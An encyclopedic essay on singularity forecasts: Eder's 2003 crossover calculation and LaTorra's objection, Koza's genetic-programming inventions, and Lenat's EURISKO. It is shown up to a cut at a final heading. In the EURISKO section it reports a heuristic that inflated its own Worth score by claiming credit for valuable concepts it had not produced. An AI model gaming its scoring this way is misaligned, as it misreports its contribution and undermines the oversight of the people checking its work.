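# Whether machine-driven invention will speed up technological progress enough to change singularity forecasts

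## A singularity forecast from January 2003 and the objection to it

A technological singularity is a point after which machine intelligence drives technological change faster than people can follow or predict. The idea goes back at least to the 1950s, when the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about ever faster progress approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual work could design still better machines, since designing machines is intellectual work, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge popularized the term in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity. Without it, he expected only a glut of technology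 that society would never properly absorb.

Authors still differ on what "singularity" means. Anders Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2010), listed nine meanings, including a general acceleration of technology and the economy, Good's runaway of self-improving machines, and a horizon beyond which prediction fails. The economist Robin Hanson uses the word for a period of extremely rapid economic growth. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, meant the rise of greater-than-human intelligence and the resulting breakdown of prediction. In his 2001 mailing-list message *Re: What is the singularity?*, he distinguished this from a mathematical singularity, where a curve fitted to, say, world population runs to infinity in a particular year. People who forecast different years for the singularity may therefore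 be predicting different events.

Good's mechanism depends on machine-driven invention, in which a computer produces a new and useful design, proof or method that people did not specify in detail. By 2003 computers had begun to do some of this, at a level far below what Good had in mind. Two members of SL4, a mailing list where Yudkowsky and others discussed the singularity, considered on 20 January 2003 whether this had brought it closer. Under the subject line "Dating TEOTWAWKI" ("the end of the world as we know it"), Dani Eder offered a method for calculating the date. About an hour later, Michael LaTorra replied that one of the numbers in the method might be too large because machines were already inventing things.

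The source for both sides of the exchange is LaTorra's reply, *RE: Dating TEOTWAWKI* (mike99, 2003), which he posted as mike99. LaTorra quotes Eder's figures in full but marks two cuts in Eder's message. One cut falls between the remark that the theory rests on economics and the figures, so any reasons Eder gave there for choosing them are missing.

### Eder's sum

Eder dated the singularity from what he called "economic crossover", the moment when computing able to do a design engineer's work costs less than the engineer. He estimated the power of a human brain at 100 to 100,000 teraflops (TFLOP/s), where one teraflop is a trillion arithmetic operations a second. A computer that worked around the clock at the rate of one design engineer would be worth about $3 million.

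A machine with a brain's worth of computing pays for itself once the price falls to $30,000 per TFLOP/s if it needs 100 TFLOP/s, or to $30 if it needs 100,000. Eder expected those prices in 5 to 20 years, which puts the crossover between 2008 and 2023. He then added seven years "to allow time to usefully deploy the computers" and arrived at 2015 to 2030. Those seven years are the deployment lag, the time between when computing becomes cheap enough for a task and when it is put to productive use.

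The $3 million figure has no stated derivation, but it is easy to find assumptions that produce it. A week has 168 hours, so a machine that never stops does the work of about four people on 40-hour weeks. If each person costs an employer $100,000 a year, $3 million buys roughly seven years of their labour. Seven years is a plausible working life for an expensive machine, though perhaps a long one for a computer.

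Eder's figures also imply that the price of a teraflop halves about every 18 months. The highest brain estimate is a thousand times the lowest, or nearly ten doublings, and this difference accounts for all 15 years between the early and late dates. At that rate, prices of $30,000 in five years and $30 in twenty years both imply a starting price of roughly $300,000 in January 2003, so the figures are at least consistent with one another.

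The whole method fits on one line:

date = 2003 + h × log₂(P × B ÷ V) + L

Here h is the time prices take to halve (1.5 years), P the starting price of a teraflop ($300,000), B the brain's power in teraflops, V the value of the machine ($3 million) and L the deployment lag (7 years). Because of the logarithm, a tenfold error in Eder's estimate of the brain's power, or of what an engineer's work is worth, would move the date by only five years. The lag is outside the logarithm, so each year of it delays the forecast date by a full year. Prices halve almost five times in seven years, so the lag moves the date as much as a 25-fold error about the brain would.

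The table changes one input at a time and leaves the others at Eder's values.

| Assumption | Economic crossover | Singularity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Eder's figures | 2008 to 2023 | 2015 to 2030 |
| No deployment lag | 2008 to 2023 | 2008 to 2023 |
| Lag of 14 years | 2008 to 2023 | 2022 to 2037 |
| Machine worth $30 million | 2003 to 2018 | 2010 to 2025 |
| Machine worth $300,000 | 2013 to 2028 | 2020 to 2035 |
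| Prices halve every 12 months | 2006 to 2016 | 2013 to 2023 |
| Prices halve every 24 months | 2010 to 2030 | 2017 to 2037 |

Eder's range is therefore too narrow, even if the method behind it is sound. It reflects only uncertainty about the brain's computing power, since the machine's value, the price trend and the lag each enter as a single number. Estimates of the brain's computing power also varied by more than a factor of a thousand. Vinge describes a workshop that the computer maker Thinking Machines Corporation held in August 1992, where one minority thought the largest computers of the day were within three orders of magnitude of the brain. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than most people believed, which could leave the machines ten orders of magnitude short. At Eder's rate of price decline, the gap between those two views corresponds to about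 35 years.

The price trend was not a safe constant either. In the essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil argued that people habitually underestimate exponential change. He forecast some 20,000 years of progress in the 21st century, measured at the rate of his own day. He argued that the growth rate itself rises, because a technology that becomes more cost-effective attracts more resources. That would shorten Eder's halving time. In 1993, Vinge had described the opposite possibility, that hardware improvement might level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the increasingly complex design work behind each new generation of chips. On that view, the falling prices in Eder's calculation already depend on machines doing some of the design work.

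### LaTorra's reply

LaTorra called the economic approach reasonable, but he thought the brain's computing power, the cost of a unit of computing and the time needed for useful deployment were all too uncertain to help much in setting a date. His objection is fair, and the table supports it.

Beyond noting that the numbers were uncertain, he suggested that one of them, the time needed for deployment, might be much shorter for the coming generation of machines than it had been for personal computers. He judged deployment by when productivity rises. As an indication, he cited an article on genetic programming by John Koza, Martin Keane and Matthew Streeter in the February 2003 issue of *Scientific American*. Genetic programming is a search method that breeds computer programs or designs by selection, recombination and mutation, and it had by then duplicated 15 patented inventions.

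LaTorra argued that useful deployment may come sooner because machines already invent, but did not explain how one leads to the other. The argument needs that explanation because a faster way to design a circuit shortens only the design stage. Someone still has to test the circuit, manufacture it and persuade customers to build it into their products. A firm that buys an inventing computer also has to find suitable problems for it and people who can run it.

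Inventing machines might shorten the lag in two ways. Owners of personal computers got little from them until they had learned to use them and rearranged their work around them. A machine that turns a specification into a finished design could do the engineer's job, with much less for anyone to learn. Inventing machines might also produce the software and procedures that other users are waiting for. But a list of reinvented circuits is weak evidence for either possibility, because it bears on what a machine can design, and the lag comes mostly from what happens after the design is finished.

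In *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, the economist Hanson (1998) made the best contemporary case for keeping a long lag. He pointed out that most production needs many inputs at once, including specialised labour, distribution and regulatory approval. A great improvement in one input usually improves the final output only a little, and the input that improves most slowly becomes a bottleneck that limits the speed of the whole process. In computing, for example, hardware was getting cheap very fast, but nobody could cut the cost of training professionals who understood both computers and the field of application nearly as quickly. Hanson also argued that if generating electricity cost almost nothing, the economy would gain little in the short term, because most of what consumers pay for electricity is for transport.

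The same reasoning, applied to design instead of generation, poses a problem for LaTorra. Free designs would help most with products held back by the work of designing them. Elsewhere many would go unused, like the unabsorbed riches Vinge imagined. Hanson concluded that the world economy takes a long time to absorb even a technology as widely useful as the computer. He argued this in general terms and did not measure the delay, so his argument supports a lag but not seven years specifically.

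Even if the lag disappeared completely, LaTorra's objection would move the forecast to 2008–2023 at the earliest, and that range would still overlap Eder's original one by eight years.

Machine-driven invention could in principle have a larger effect through other parts of the calculation. If computers improved the design of computers, prices might fall faster, and a halving time of 12 months instead of 18 would bring the late date forward by seven years even if the lag stayed the same. The brain might also be the wrong standard. A program that designs circuits need not match an engineer's whole brain, and on Eder's figures any system that could do the engineer's work with 10 TFLOP/s had already reached crossover in January 2003. However, Eder specified "general design tasks", and circuit design is only one kind. LaTorra made neither argument, though both are arguably better uses of his evidence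 than the one he chose, because they concern design itself.

### Other forecasts of the time

Eder's forecast was, if anything, cautious compared with Yudkowsky's. *Re: When Singularity?* (Yudkowsky, 2002) gave a range of 2005 to 2020, with 2008 to 2015 more likely, so Eder's earliest date was the end of Yudkowsky's favoured range. Yudkowsky was answering a correspondent who had found a range of 2008 to 2025 in the archives for January 2001 and asked whether anything had changed. He did not remember the earlier forecast and gave no reason for the new one. In an older message, *Re: Singularity?* (1999), Yudkowsky guessed that other AI researchers would need until 2020 if he were not running things, and he wanted to finish the job by 2005. A date of that sort is partly a personal work plan, and it contains no calculation to check.

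Other people made forecasts by fitting curves. An October 2000 message titled *Financial singularity* discussed a paper that extended trends in population and finance and found a singularity between 2050 and 2060. The message's writer was not much impressed, because the model ended up with so many adjustable parameters that a reasonable fit was no great achievement.

Hanson's essay put fast growth about a century and a half away, and its reasoning has almost nothing in common with Eder's. Hanson argued that as long as people save a modest part of their wealth, their impatience largely sets the rate of return, and better technology mainly leads them to save more. Growth can become explosive only when saving approaches a limit, after which further improvements in technology raise the growth rate. To measure how close saving was to that limit, Hanson divided the share of capital used to make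 more capital by the fraction of an investment's return that the investor keeps. Under his assumptions about attitudes to risk, the limit is near 100%. He estimated the ratio at 34% in 1825, 50% in 1905 and 68% in 1995. If it kept rising by 18 percentage points every 90 years, as it did from 1905 to 1995, it would reach 100% around 2155.

The estimates behind that extrapolation are rough; the 1825 figure rests on data from seven countries. Hanson also allowed that a single technology might bring the fast mode sooner. It would have to raise the return on the worst investment that anyone in the world still makes, and so improve nearly every form of capital. An invention machine might qualify if it could design anything, but one confined to circuits falls well short. Hanson later gave more weight to a sudden change. In a passage that Econlib (2008) quotes, he reasoned that growth would quickly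 speed up by a factor of 60 to 250 if a new transition resembled the previous two, the latest of which was the Industrial Revolution.

Vinge's forecast is the closest to Eder's. In 1993 he wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He based this largely on the steady improvement of hardware, as Eder later did. Vinge's *Technological Singularity*, the version of the essay with comments he added ten years later, still calls the range reasonable. Both forecasts end in 2030, but they date different events. Vinge's range covers the creation of a superhuman mind, and he set no fixed period for what came next. He wrote that a "hard takeoff" might take a few hundred hours, while a "soft" one could last decades, perhaps more than a century. Eder's seven years are in effect a guess between the two.

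In his 2003 comments, Vinge also addressed a weakness that his forecast shares with Eder's, which is that both treat hardware as the bottleneck. Eder's calculation has no term for software. Eder assumes that once a brain's worth of computing is cheap enough, an engineer's worth of design work will follow, either at once or within the seven years. Vinge now thought the strongest argument against a singularity was that people might build the hardware and never learn to organise it. He proposed a half-serious law that the effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of the effectiveness of the hardware. Under such a law, each thousandfold gain in hardware would add the same amount to what the software could do, and cheap teraflops might never be enough to do an engineer's work.

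He said two trends to watch in the coming years were progress with large software projects and progress in applying biological methods to massively parallel computers. The project LaTorra had read about was an example of the second, a program that evolved circuits by mutation and recombination on a machine built from 1,000 Pentium chips.

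## What genetic programming had invented by 2003

That program was the work of John Koza, a consulting professor at Stanford University, and a small group of colleagues. Koza had been breeding computer programs since 1987. He often described the goal, in words he attributed to the machine learning pioneer Arthur Samuel, as getting computers to do what needs to be done without being told exactly how. LaTorra's objection to Eder depends on how far the group had got by January 2003.

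### How the search works

Koza (2004), in *Introduction to Genetic Programming*, explains the method with an example small enough to check by hand. The computer stores each program as a tree. In x + 1, the plus sign is the trunk and x and 1 are its branches. In a longer formula, each branch may have branches of its own. The computer can replace any branch with another, and the program will still run.

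1. The computer builds a population of random programs out of functions and inputs that people have chosen.
2. It runs each program and scores it with a fitness measure, a rule written by people for grading candidates.
3. It draws programs at random to serve as parents, giving those with better scores a better chance.
4. It fills a new population with their offspring. Some are plain copies. Some are mutants, in which a new random branch replaces an old one. Most come from crossover, in which two parents swap branches.
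5. It returns to step 2 and repeats until a program scores well enough or the allotted generations run out.

Because the draw is random, the best program may leave no offspring, and a poor one occasionally leaves some. The method therefore differs from searches that only build on the best design found so far. This can help because a poor design may still contain a part that a better one needs.

In Koza's example, the target is x² + x + 1 for x between −1 and 1, and the population has four programs. A program's error is the area between its curve and the target's, and the run ends when a program's error falls below 0.1.

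| Generation | Program | Origin | Error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | x + 1 | random | 0.67 |
| 0 | x² + 1 | random | 1.00 |
| 0 | 2 | random | 1.70 |
| 0 | x | random | 2.67 |
| 1 | x + 1 | copy | 0.67 |
| 1 | 1 | mutation of 2 | 1.00 |
| 1 | x | crossover of x + 1 and x² + 1 | 2.67 |
| 1 | x² + x + 1 | the same crossover | 0 |

One parent was x + 1, and the computer stored the other as x·x + 1. The crossover swapped the whole of the first parent with a single x from the second. One offspring was just x, no better than the worst program in the first generation. The other combined parts of both parents into (x + 1)·x + 1, which multiplies out to the target, x² + x + 1.

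A real search seldom finds a solution in one generation. For the target x⁴ + x³ + x² + x, Koza used 500 programs and 21 data points. Each new generation consisted of 450 offspring from crossover, 45 copies and 5 mutants. The best random program was equivalent to x times eˣ, with a total error of 4.47. By generation 2 the best error was 2.57, and in generation 34 a program matched the target exactly. It contained cos(x − x), a roundabout way of writing 1, because nobody had supplied that number.

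### Growing a circuit

Circuits are harder to breed than formulas because a circuit is a network with loops, which does not fit naturally into a tree. Koza's group therefore bred programs that build circuits. Each program starts from an "embryo", a trivial circuit with one or two modifiable wires between an input and an output. Some instructions turn a wire into a capacitor or an inductor. Others duplicate a component in series or in parallel, or connect a point to ground or to a distant part of the circuit. A small branch of arithmetic sets each component's value. Swapping branches can change the circuit's layout, its component values or both, so people don't need to fix either in advance.

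Software converts the finished circuit into a list of parts and connections and passes it to SPICE, a standard circuit simulator. SPICE calculates how the circuit would behave, and the fitness measure grades that behaviour. A computer can try so many designs because nobody has to build them during the search.

One task was a low-pass filter, a circuit that lets low frequencies through and blocks high ones. The specification required it to pass signals below 1,000 Hz to within 30 millivolts and to let through no more than 1 millivolt above 2,000 Hz. The fitness measure sampled the output at 101 frequencies from 1 Hz to 100,000 Hz and computed

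F = Σ W(fᵢ) × d(fᵢ)

Here d is the gap between the actual and the ideal voltage at frequency fᵢ, and W is a weight that is small for tolerable gaps and large for intolerable ones. Populations ranged from 1,000 to 320,000 circuits.

*Human-competitive results produced by genetic programming* (Koza, 2010) compares the best circuits from the start and end of one such run. The best circuit in the first random generation had a single working part, a capacitor connecting the signal to ground. High frequencies pass through a capacitor more easily than low ones, so even this circuit filtered a little. The final circuit was a ladder of seven rungs, each with one capacitor to ground and one inductor in the path of the signal. It met the specification and infringed a patent that George Campbell of American Telephone and Telegraph (AT&T) had received in 1917.

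The modest start is typical because two capacitors and two inductors help only if all four are in the right places and have compatible values, which a random program almost never produces. The search has to improve on designs that barely work, so it needs a fitness measure that gives partial credit. If a filter could only pass or fail, every circuit in the first generation would fail, and selection could not favor any of them.

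Once the group had a working filter, it could add other goals. In one series of runs that also decided where each part went on the board, an early circuit that met the specification had 16 components and covered 1,775 units of area. By generation 138 the search had reduced this to eight components and 359 units. Koza, Bennett and Stiffelman (1999), in *Genetic Programming as a Darwinian Invention Machine*, added a penalty for resembling Campbell's ladder and obtained an equivalent filter without the ladder's key characteristics. A firm might well pay for a design that avoids a competitor's patent in this way.

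### Negative feedback

The most famous invention on Koza's list is negative feedback, which Harold Black of AT&T devised in 1927 to reduce distortion in amplifiers. Black's idea was to feed part of an amplifier's output back to the input and subtract it. If the amplifier multiplies a signal by A, and a fraction β of the output comes back, the overall gain is

A ÷ (1 + Aβ)

With A = 1,000 and β = 0.1, the overall gain is 9.90. If the amplifier weakens by a tenth, so that A falls to 900, the overall gain drops only to 9.89. The designer gives up about 99% of the amplification in exchange for an amplifier whose behaviour hardly depends on its imperfect parts. Engineers of the 1920s wanted more gain, and the prevailing approach, which Edwin Howard Armstrong of Westinghouse championed, fed the output back to add to the input.

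In *Invention and creativity in automated design by means of genetic programming*, Koza, Keane and colleagues (2005) gave the search Black's stated goal of reducing distortion, and it arrived at negative feedback. They argue that such an invention needs a "flash of genius", a step that does not follow logically from existing knowledge. An evolutionary search takes many such steps because mutation and crossover do not depend on accepted ideas.

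That argument is partly convincing. The result does show that prejudice in favour of positive feedback did not hinder the computer. But any random process makes illogical steps. A test turns them into inventions by picking out the few good ones, and in this case the test came from Black. By the time Koza's group wrote that test down, engineers had known for 70 years that distortion was the right thing to measure and that a solution existed.

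Black's history also bears on LaTorra's argument about deployment. Black made the invention in 1927 and applied for a patent in August 1928, but the patent office did not grant two of the patents on it until December 1937. A machine that produced the design overnight would not have shortened the nine years between application and grant.

### The count

In a mid-2003 article, Koza, Keane and Streeter counted at least 36 "human-competitive" results, 21 of them involving previously patented inventions. The group's book *Genetic Programming IV*, published the same year, divides the 36 into 15 that match 20th-century patents, six that match patents issued after 1 January 2000, two new inventions and 13 other results, according to its abstract in *John Koza's Publications*. Researchers outside Koza's group produced eight of the 36, including six in quantum computing by Lee Spector and colleagues.

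Koza calls a result human-competitive if it meets at least one of eight tests. The last column of the table counts the results claimed to meet each test in his April 2004 list, excluding a NASA antenna that had brought the total to 37. Many results are counted under several tests, so the column adds up to more than 36.

| Test | What the result must be | Claims |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | A past patented invention, an improvement on one, or patentable today | 24 |
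| B | At least as good as a result that a peer-reviewed journal once accepted as new | 5 |
| C | At least as good as a result in an archive that recognised experts maintain | 1 |
| D | Publishable today as a new scientific result, whoever or whatever produced it | 9 |
| E | At least as good as the latest in a series of ever better human solutions to an old problem | 5 |
| F | At least as good as something its field considered an achievement when it was new | 16 |
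| G | A solution to a problem of indisputable difficulty | 8 |
| H | A winner, or a respectable competitor, in a regulated contest with people or their programs | 2 |

These tests set very different standards. One result was a rule for a well-studied problem about cellular automata (grids of simple cells that update in step), and it beat every rule people had written. Another was a soccer-playing program that finished in the middle of a field of 34 human-written programs. Koza claimed only test A, or only A and F, for 16 of the 36 results, and all 16 match existing patents. He claimed test D, the most direct test of whether a result was new to science, for only nine.

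An improvement on a patented design may already be known. The group evolved a circuit that sorts seven items in 16 steps, two fewer than a circuit patented in 1962. But after that patent, Robert Floyd and Donald Knuth had already found a 16-step version by hand, which Knuth published in 1973.

*Evolving Inventions* (Koza, Keane and Streeter 2003), the magazine article LaTorra cited, counts 15 previously patented inventions "in the field of electronics", including six patented after January 2000. The book lists 21, made up of 15 inventions patented in the 20th century and the six recent ones. Two of the 21 are industrial controllers, and four are whole families of patents, such as amplifiers, with no single patent to match. Removing the controllers and the families leaves exactly 15, which may be how the authors arrived at the article's total. Another paper by the same three authors that year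 counted 16. These differences don't affect LaTorra's argument much, but "15 patents" understates the group's own count.

The six recent patents attracted the most attention. They belonged to IBM, Lucent, Infineon, Conexant, Mitsumi and a Korean university, and Koza and colleagues took them to represent the current frontiers of research. That is generous, because a patent office checks that an invention is new, useful and not obvious, and many minor refinements pass that test.

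Only one of the six evolved circuits, the match for Infineon's tunable filter, infringed the patent. Some of the others used the same principle in a different arrangement, and others did not resemble the patented design. Koza explains that a patent covers one solution among many and that nothing in the search favors the one a person thought of. These differences make the results more inventive than copies would be, but also harder to judge, because the claim that an unfamiliar circuit is as good as the patented one depends on the simulator and the fitness measure. Koza concedes that a fitness measure generally leaves out some of what the original inventor had in mind.

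The two new inventions are better evidence than any of the reinventions. Both are industrial controllers, which compare what a machine is doing with what it should be doing and correct the difference, as cruise control does with a car's speed. The widely used PID controller responds to the present error, the accumulated past error and the error's rate of change. Engineers set the weight of each using published tuning rules, notably the Ziegler–Nichols rules of 1942 and the Åström–Hägglund rules of 1995.

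Koza's group evolved tuning rules that outperformed both sets, along with three controllers of other designs that outperformed PID controllers tuned by either set. Nobody knew of these solutions beforehand. On 12 July 2002, Keane, Koza and Streeter applied for a patent, which they received in January 2005. The new rules are general formulas that an engineer can apply to many machines, while an evolved filter meets one specification. LaTorra would have had a stronger case with these two inventions than with the 15 duplicates.

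### Did more computing bring better inventions?

Koza (2003) reported in *Routine high-return human-competitive machine learning* that qualitatively better results arrived "in synchrony with" five roughly tenfold increases in computer time. If this pattern holds, machine-driven invention will keep improving as long as computing keeps getting cheaper, and LaTorra has some reason to expect much more machine-driven invention by the time Eder's crossover arrives.

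The evidence is a table of the five computers the group used between 1987 and 2002. A petacycle is 10¹⁵ ticks of a processor's clock.

| Machine | Years in use | Petacycles a day | Human-competitive results | Most advanced kind of result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Texas Instruments LISP machine, one processor | 1987–1994 | 0.00216 | 0 | Toy problems |
| Transtech, 64 processors | 1994–1997 | 0.02 | 2 | Results unrelated to patents |
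| Parsytec, 64 processors | 1995–2000 | 0.44 | 12 | Matches to 20th-century patents |
| Alpha, 70 processors | 1999–2001 | 3.2 | 2 | Circuits complete with physical layout |
| Pentium II, 1,000 processors | 2000–2002 | 30 | 12 | Matches to post-2000 patents, then two new inventions |

The last machine was 13,900 times as fast as the first. The new controllers also took runs of about 28.8 days, compared with the group's usual 3.4. Koza counts the longer runs as a further 9.3-fold increase, for a total of 130,660-fold, though 28.8 divided by 3.4 is closer to 8.5. With either ratio, the total increase is about five orders of magnitude.

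The inventions probably needed this hardware. Each of the post-2000 circuits took about 80 hours, or 100 petacycles, on the Pentium machine. At the speeds in the table, the same run would have taken a month on the Alpha machine, more than seven months on the Parsytec and nearly 14 years on the Transtech. It would have taken about 127 years on the LISP machine, so the group could not have evolved these circuits in 1987, whatever other ideas it had.

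This does not show that the hardware was enough, because the methods changed too. Koza was using reusable subroutines by 1992 and devoted a book to them in 1994. His group began growing circuits from embryos in 1996, and later added physical layout and general formulas with free variables. In another 2003 paper listed in *John Koza's Publications*, Koza, Streeter and Keane call the results "the direct consequence of a group of techniques", many of them unique to genetic programming. Both explanations may be true, since a better method can be useless without the computing to run it. Measuring how much the computing contributed would require running the same method on the same problem with different amounts of computing, but in this table the method, the problem and the amount of computing all change together.

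The choice of problems is a more serious difficulty. Koza's scale of quality runs from toy problems through 20th-century patents and 21st-century patents to new inventions. The difference between the two patent levels is when the patent was issued, which is a poor measure of how hard the invention was to make. Negative feedback is a 20th-century patent, and few engineers would rank a low-voltage circuit from 2001 above it. The older machines also had little chance to match patents issued after January 2000, because they were mostly used before then.

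The timing within the last row supports the same conclusion. In August 2001 Koza said in MIT Technology Review's *Origin of the Patents* (2001) that the group had matched no very recent patents five months earlier, but had now matched two and had four more in progress. The Pentium machine had been in use since 2000, so a new computer doesn't explain the change. It most likely came from the decision to go after recent patents and the work of setting up the problems.

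The number of results does not follow computing closely either. The Alpha machine was seven times as fast as the Parsytec but produced only two results, compared with the Parsytec's 12. The Pentium machine was 68 times as fast as the Parsytec and also produced 12, in fewer years. If each ran continuously for the whole period in the table, the Pentium machine used very roughly 27 times as much computing per result as the Parsytec. The later problems were probably harder to simulate, which would explain some of this.

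Falling prices explain only part of the group's gain in computing power. At the rate Koza assumes, a doubling every 18 months, a machine bought in 2000 would be about 400 times as fast as one bought in 1987. The group's was 13,900 times as fast. The remaining factor of about 34 came largely from running 1,000 processors instead of one, an increase that a laboratory cannot repeat every decade without paying for it.

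Suppose, though, that Koza was right and each tenfold increase in computing raises quality by one step. This is close to the half-serious law in Vinge's 2003 comments that software improves only with the logarithm of the hardware. If the price of computing halves every 18 months, the same money buys ten times as much after five years. Inventing machines would then improve at a steady rate of one step every five years, and the faster progress that a singularity requires would have to come from somewhere else. The machines might start to improve the methods or the chips, but up to 2003 people had made all the improvements to both.

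Koza put the human brain at 10¹⁵ operations a second, or 1,000 TFLOP/s, which is well inside Eder's range. A four-week run on the Pentium machine came to about 860 petacycles. If one processor cycle counts as one operation, which is a crude assumption, the two patentable controllers took the equivalent of about 14 minutes of a brain's computing. No engineer improves on 60 years of tuning rules in that time, so either the brain's raw computing power is a poor guide to what design work requires, or people did much of the work before the run began.

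## How much of the inventing people still did

Genetic programming can find only designs that its ingredients can express, and people choose the ingredients, so critics could say that the machine had searched a space people built for it. Koza never disputed that people choose the ingredients. In *A Genetic Programming Tutorial*, Koza and Poli list five things a person must supply before a run. They write that the first two define the search space and that the fitness measure implicitly sets the goal. The dispute was over how much of the invention those five choices already contained.

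### Setting up a filter problem

Koza's low-pass filter shows what each choice involves.

| Preparatory step | For the low-pass filter | What the person had to know |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Terminals | Numbers for computing component values, and an instruction that ends a branch | What values real components can have |
| Functions | Instructions that insert a capacitor or an inductor, duplicate it or connect it to ground | That these components are enough and transistors can stay out |
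| Fitness measure | Weighted error at 101 frequencies | Which frequencies matter and how much error is tolerable |
| Run parameters | Population size, maximum program size, rates of crossover and mutation | What has worked on similar problems |
| Stopping rule | A circuit that meets the specification, or a maximum number of generations | When more searching stops being worth the time |

Koza and Poli call the last two steps administrative, which is fair. A badly chosen population size wastes computing, but the choice doesn't supply the search with any knowledge of electronics. The choice of functions does, because leaving out transistors builds in the fact that filters can work without them, which somebody once had to discover.

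The fitness measure contains the most expertise. It has to leave a gap between the signals to pass (below 1,000 Hz) and those to block (above 2,000 Hz), because no real circuit switches from passing everything to blocking everything at a single frequency. Koza and Poli add that practical fitness measures often combine competing goals. Whoever combines them has to decide, for example, how much extra board area a cleaner signal is worth, and such decisions are a large part of an engineer's job.

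The simulator is not a separate step, but the fitness measure is useless without it. SPICE contains equations for how each component behaves, which physicists and engineers had worked out over decades.

However, the search chose the layout and the component values itself, and people seldom intervened once a run had started. When an engineer had already specified the problem this well, the machine did the design.

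### Koza's A/I ratio

Koza replied to the critics by comparing what the machine delivers (the A, for "artificial") with the intelligence that people put in (the I). He called this the A/I ratio and argued that genetic programming had a high one. In *Human-competitive machine intelligence by means of genetic programming* (2000), he described the results as "non-trivial, non-tailored, computer-generated programs". "Non-tailored" is the important word here. According to Koza and Poli, a single set of circuit functions can serve for amplifiers, active filters, voltage references and any other circuit made of the same components.

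This is a good argument about one part of the human input. Suppose it takes F hours to prepare the functions and the simulator, and m hours more to set up each problem. Over n problems, the human input per problem is

I = F ÷ n + m

If, for example, F were 1,000 hours and m were 40, the first circuit would take 1,040 hours of human work. Over 20 circuits, the average would fall to 90 hours per circuit, but it could never fall below 40. Reuse spreads the work on the shared ingredients across circuits, but somebody still has to write a new fitness measure for each new kind of circuit.

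The ratio is hard to measure because neither half has a unit. Counting patents for A would give Campbell's filter the same weight as a new set of tuning rules. It would be better to measure hours, by giving the same specifications to engineers with and without genetic programming and comparing how long each group worked. Koza's table of his five computers doesn't list the hours his team worked, so his description of the ratio as "high" is his own judgement.

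LaTorra's argument depends on m, the missing figure for expert labour. Cheaper computing lowers the cost of a run but does not reduce m. Eder's economic crossover requires a machine that replaces the engineer, and a machine that needs a week of an engineer's time for every problem does not do that, though it may be an excellent tool.

### EURISKO's war fleet

Douglas Lenat, a Stanford computer scientist who created an inventing program, estimated the human share of the inventing. He conceived the program, EURISKO, in 1976 as the successor to his thesis program, AM (Automated Mathematician). AM started with 115 concepts from set theory and about 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb. *What makes a theorem interesting?* (2026) describes how the heuristics rated each concept, for instance by its number of examples or its links to concepts already rated interesting. AM used these ratings to choose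 what to explore next.

Lenat's program AM went from combining sets to addition, multiplication and divisors, and then to primes, the numbers with exactly two divisors. After about 200 discoveries, it began to define things like numbers that are both odd and even. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) reports that the share of good concepts fell from 62.5% to less than 10%. Lenat thought the heuristics were at fault, because he had written them for sets and AM was now working with numbers.

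EURISKO could therefore revise its heuristics as well. It stored each one in the same form as any other concept, with a "Worth" between 0 and 1,000 that rose or fell with experience. The program chose a topic, then a task, then heuristics that might help, and recorded the resources each had used and what it had produced. One heuristic was to look for special cases of anything that was sometimes useful but sometimes just slow. The heuristic fitted its own description, so EURISKO used it to produce several narrower versions of the same heuristic, one of which was useful.

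EURISKO's best-known success was in Traveller, a war game whose players spend a trillion imaginary credits on a fleet of spaceships. Each ship had about 50 parameters and a fleet could have up to 100 ships, so there were far too many combinations to try them all. Lenat entered 146 concepts from the game by hand and supplied a starting fleet of 20 large ships. The program altered the fleet, fought simulated battles and turned the differences between winners and losers into design rules.

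After some 10,000 battles, EURISKO had a fleet of 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and armed with small weapons. Most opponents brought about 20 ships, each with one enormous gun. EURISKO's fleet won the national tournament in July 1981, although nobody connected with the program had ever played the game.

Lenat went through the program's output every morning, removing heuristics that looked wrong and rewarding good ones. This supervision was necessary. Johnson describes a heuristic that did nothing useful but kept raising its own Worth by finding the most valuable new concepts and entering its name as their creator.

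In *EURISKO*, Lenat credited himself with about 60% of the victory and the program with about 40%, and added that neither could have won alone. In Koza's terms, that is an A/I ratio of two to three. Lenat gave no calculation, and it is unclear whether his 60% includes the 146 concepts and the starting fleet.

One ship shows how difficult it is to divide the credit between person and program. In *Heuristic Search for New Microcircuit Structures*, Lenat, Sutherland and Gibbons recall a simulated battle that destroyed every ship in a fleet except a lifeboat too agile to hit. EURISKO had designed the lifeboat but did not fully register the importance of its survival. Lenat did, and he made sure that the tournament fleet had such a ship. In the final, he pointed out to his opponent that if EURISKO were losing, the lifeboat could hold the line while the other ships withdrew for repairs, and the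 opponent surrendered.

EURISKO deserves more credit for its second victory than for its first. The organisers changed the rules for 1982 and published the final version only a week or so before the tournament. Lenat told Johnson that this would have been too little time the year before. But many of the general rules that EURISKO had already found still held, including one that recommended nearly extreme values for almost every parameter. Unlike Koza's group, which reused ingredients that people had made, EURISKO reused some of its own, though only within one game.

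Lenat also worked with William Sutherland and the Stanford electrical engineer James Gibbons to apply EURISKO to three-dimensional chips. In the first experiment, the program combined regions of silicon with different electrical properties and quickly rediscovered the MOSFET, the junction diode and the bipolar transistor. Lenat and his colleagues call this unsurprising because all three were "short sentences" in the language they had defined for the program.

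Their remark suggests a rough way to judge how much a search contributes. If a design takes only a few steps to express in the language people supplied, whoever wrote the language did most of the inventing. Koza's filter, with 14 components in the right places, takes many more steps, which suggests that the search contributed more.

Going further at that level would have required many physical equations, so the team switched to a simpler model that treated each region as a tile. Exhaustive search produced few useful designs, though one week-long run found a very compact memory element. When EURISKO searched the tiles with heuristics, it almost immediately found a seven-region device that computed two logic functions, NAND and OR, at the same time. Gibbons fabricated it in April 1982.

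### What AM's critics found

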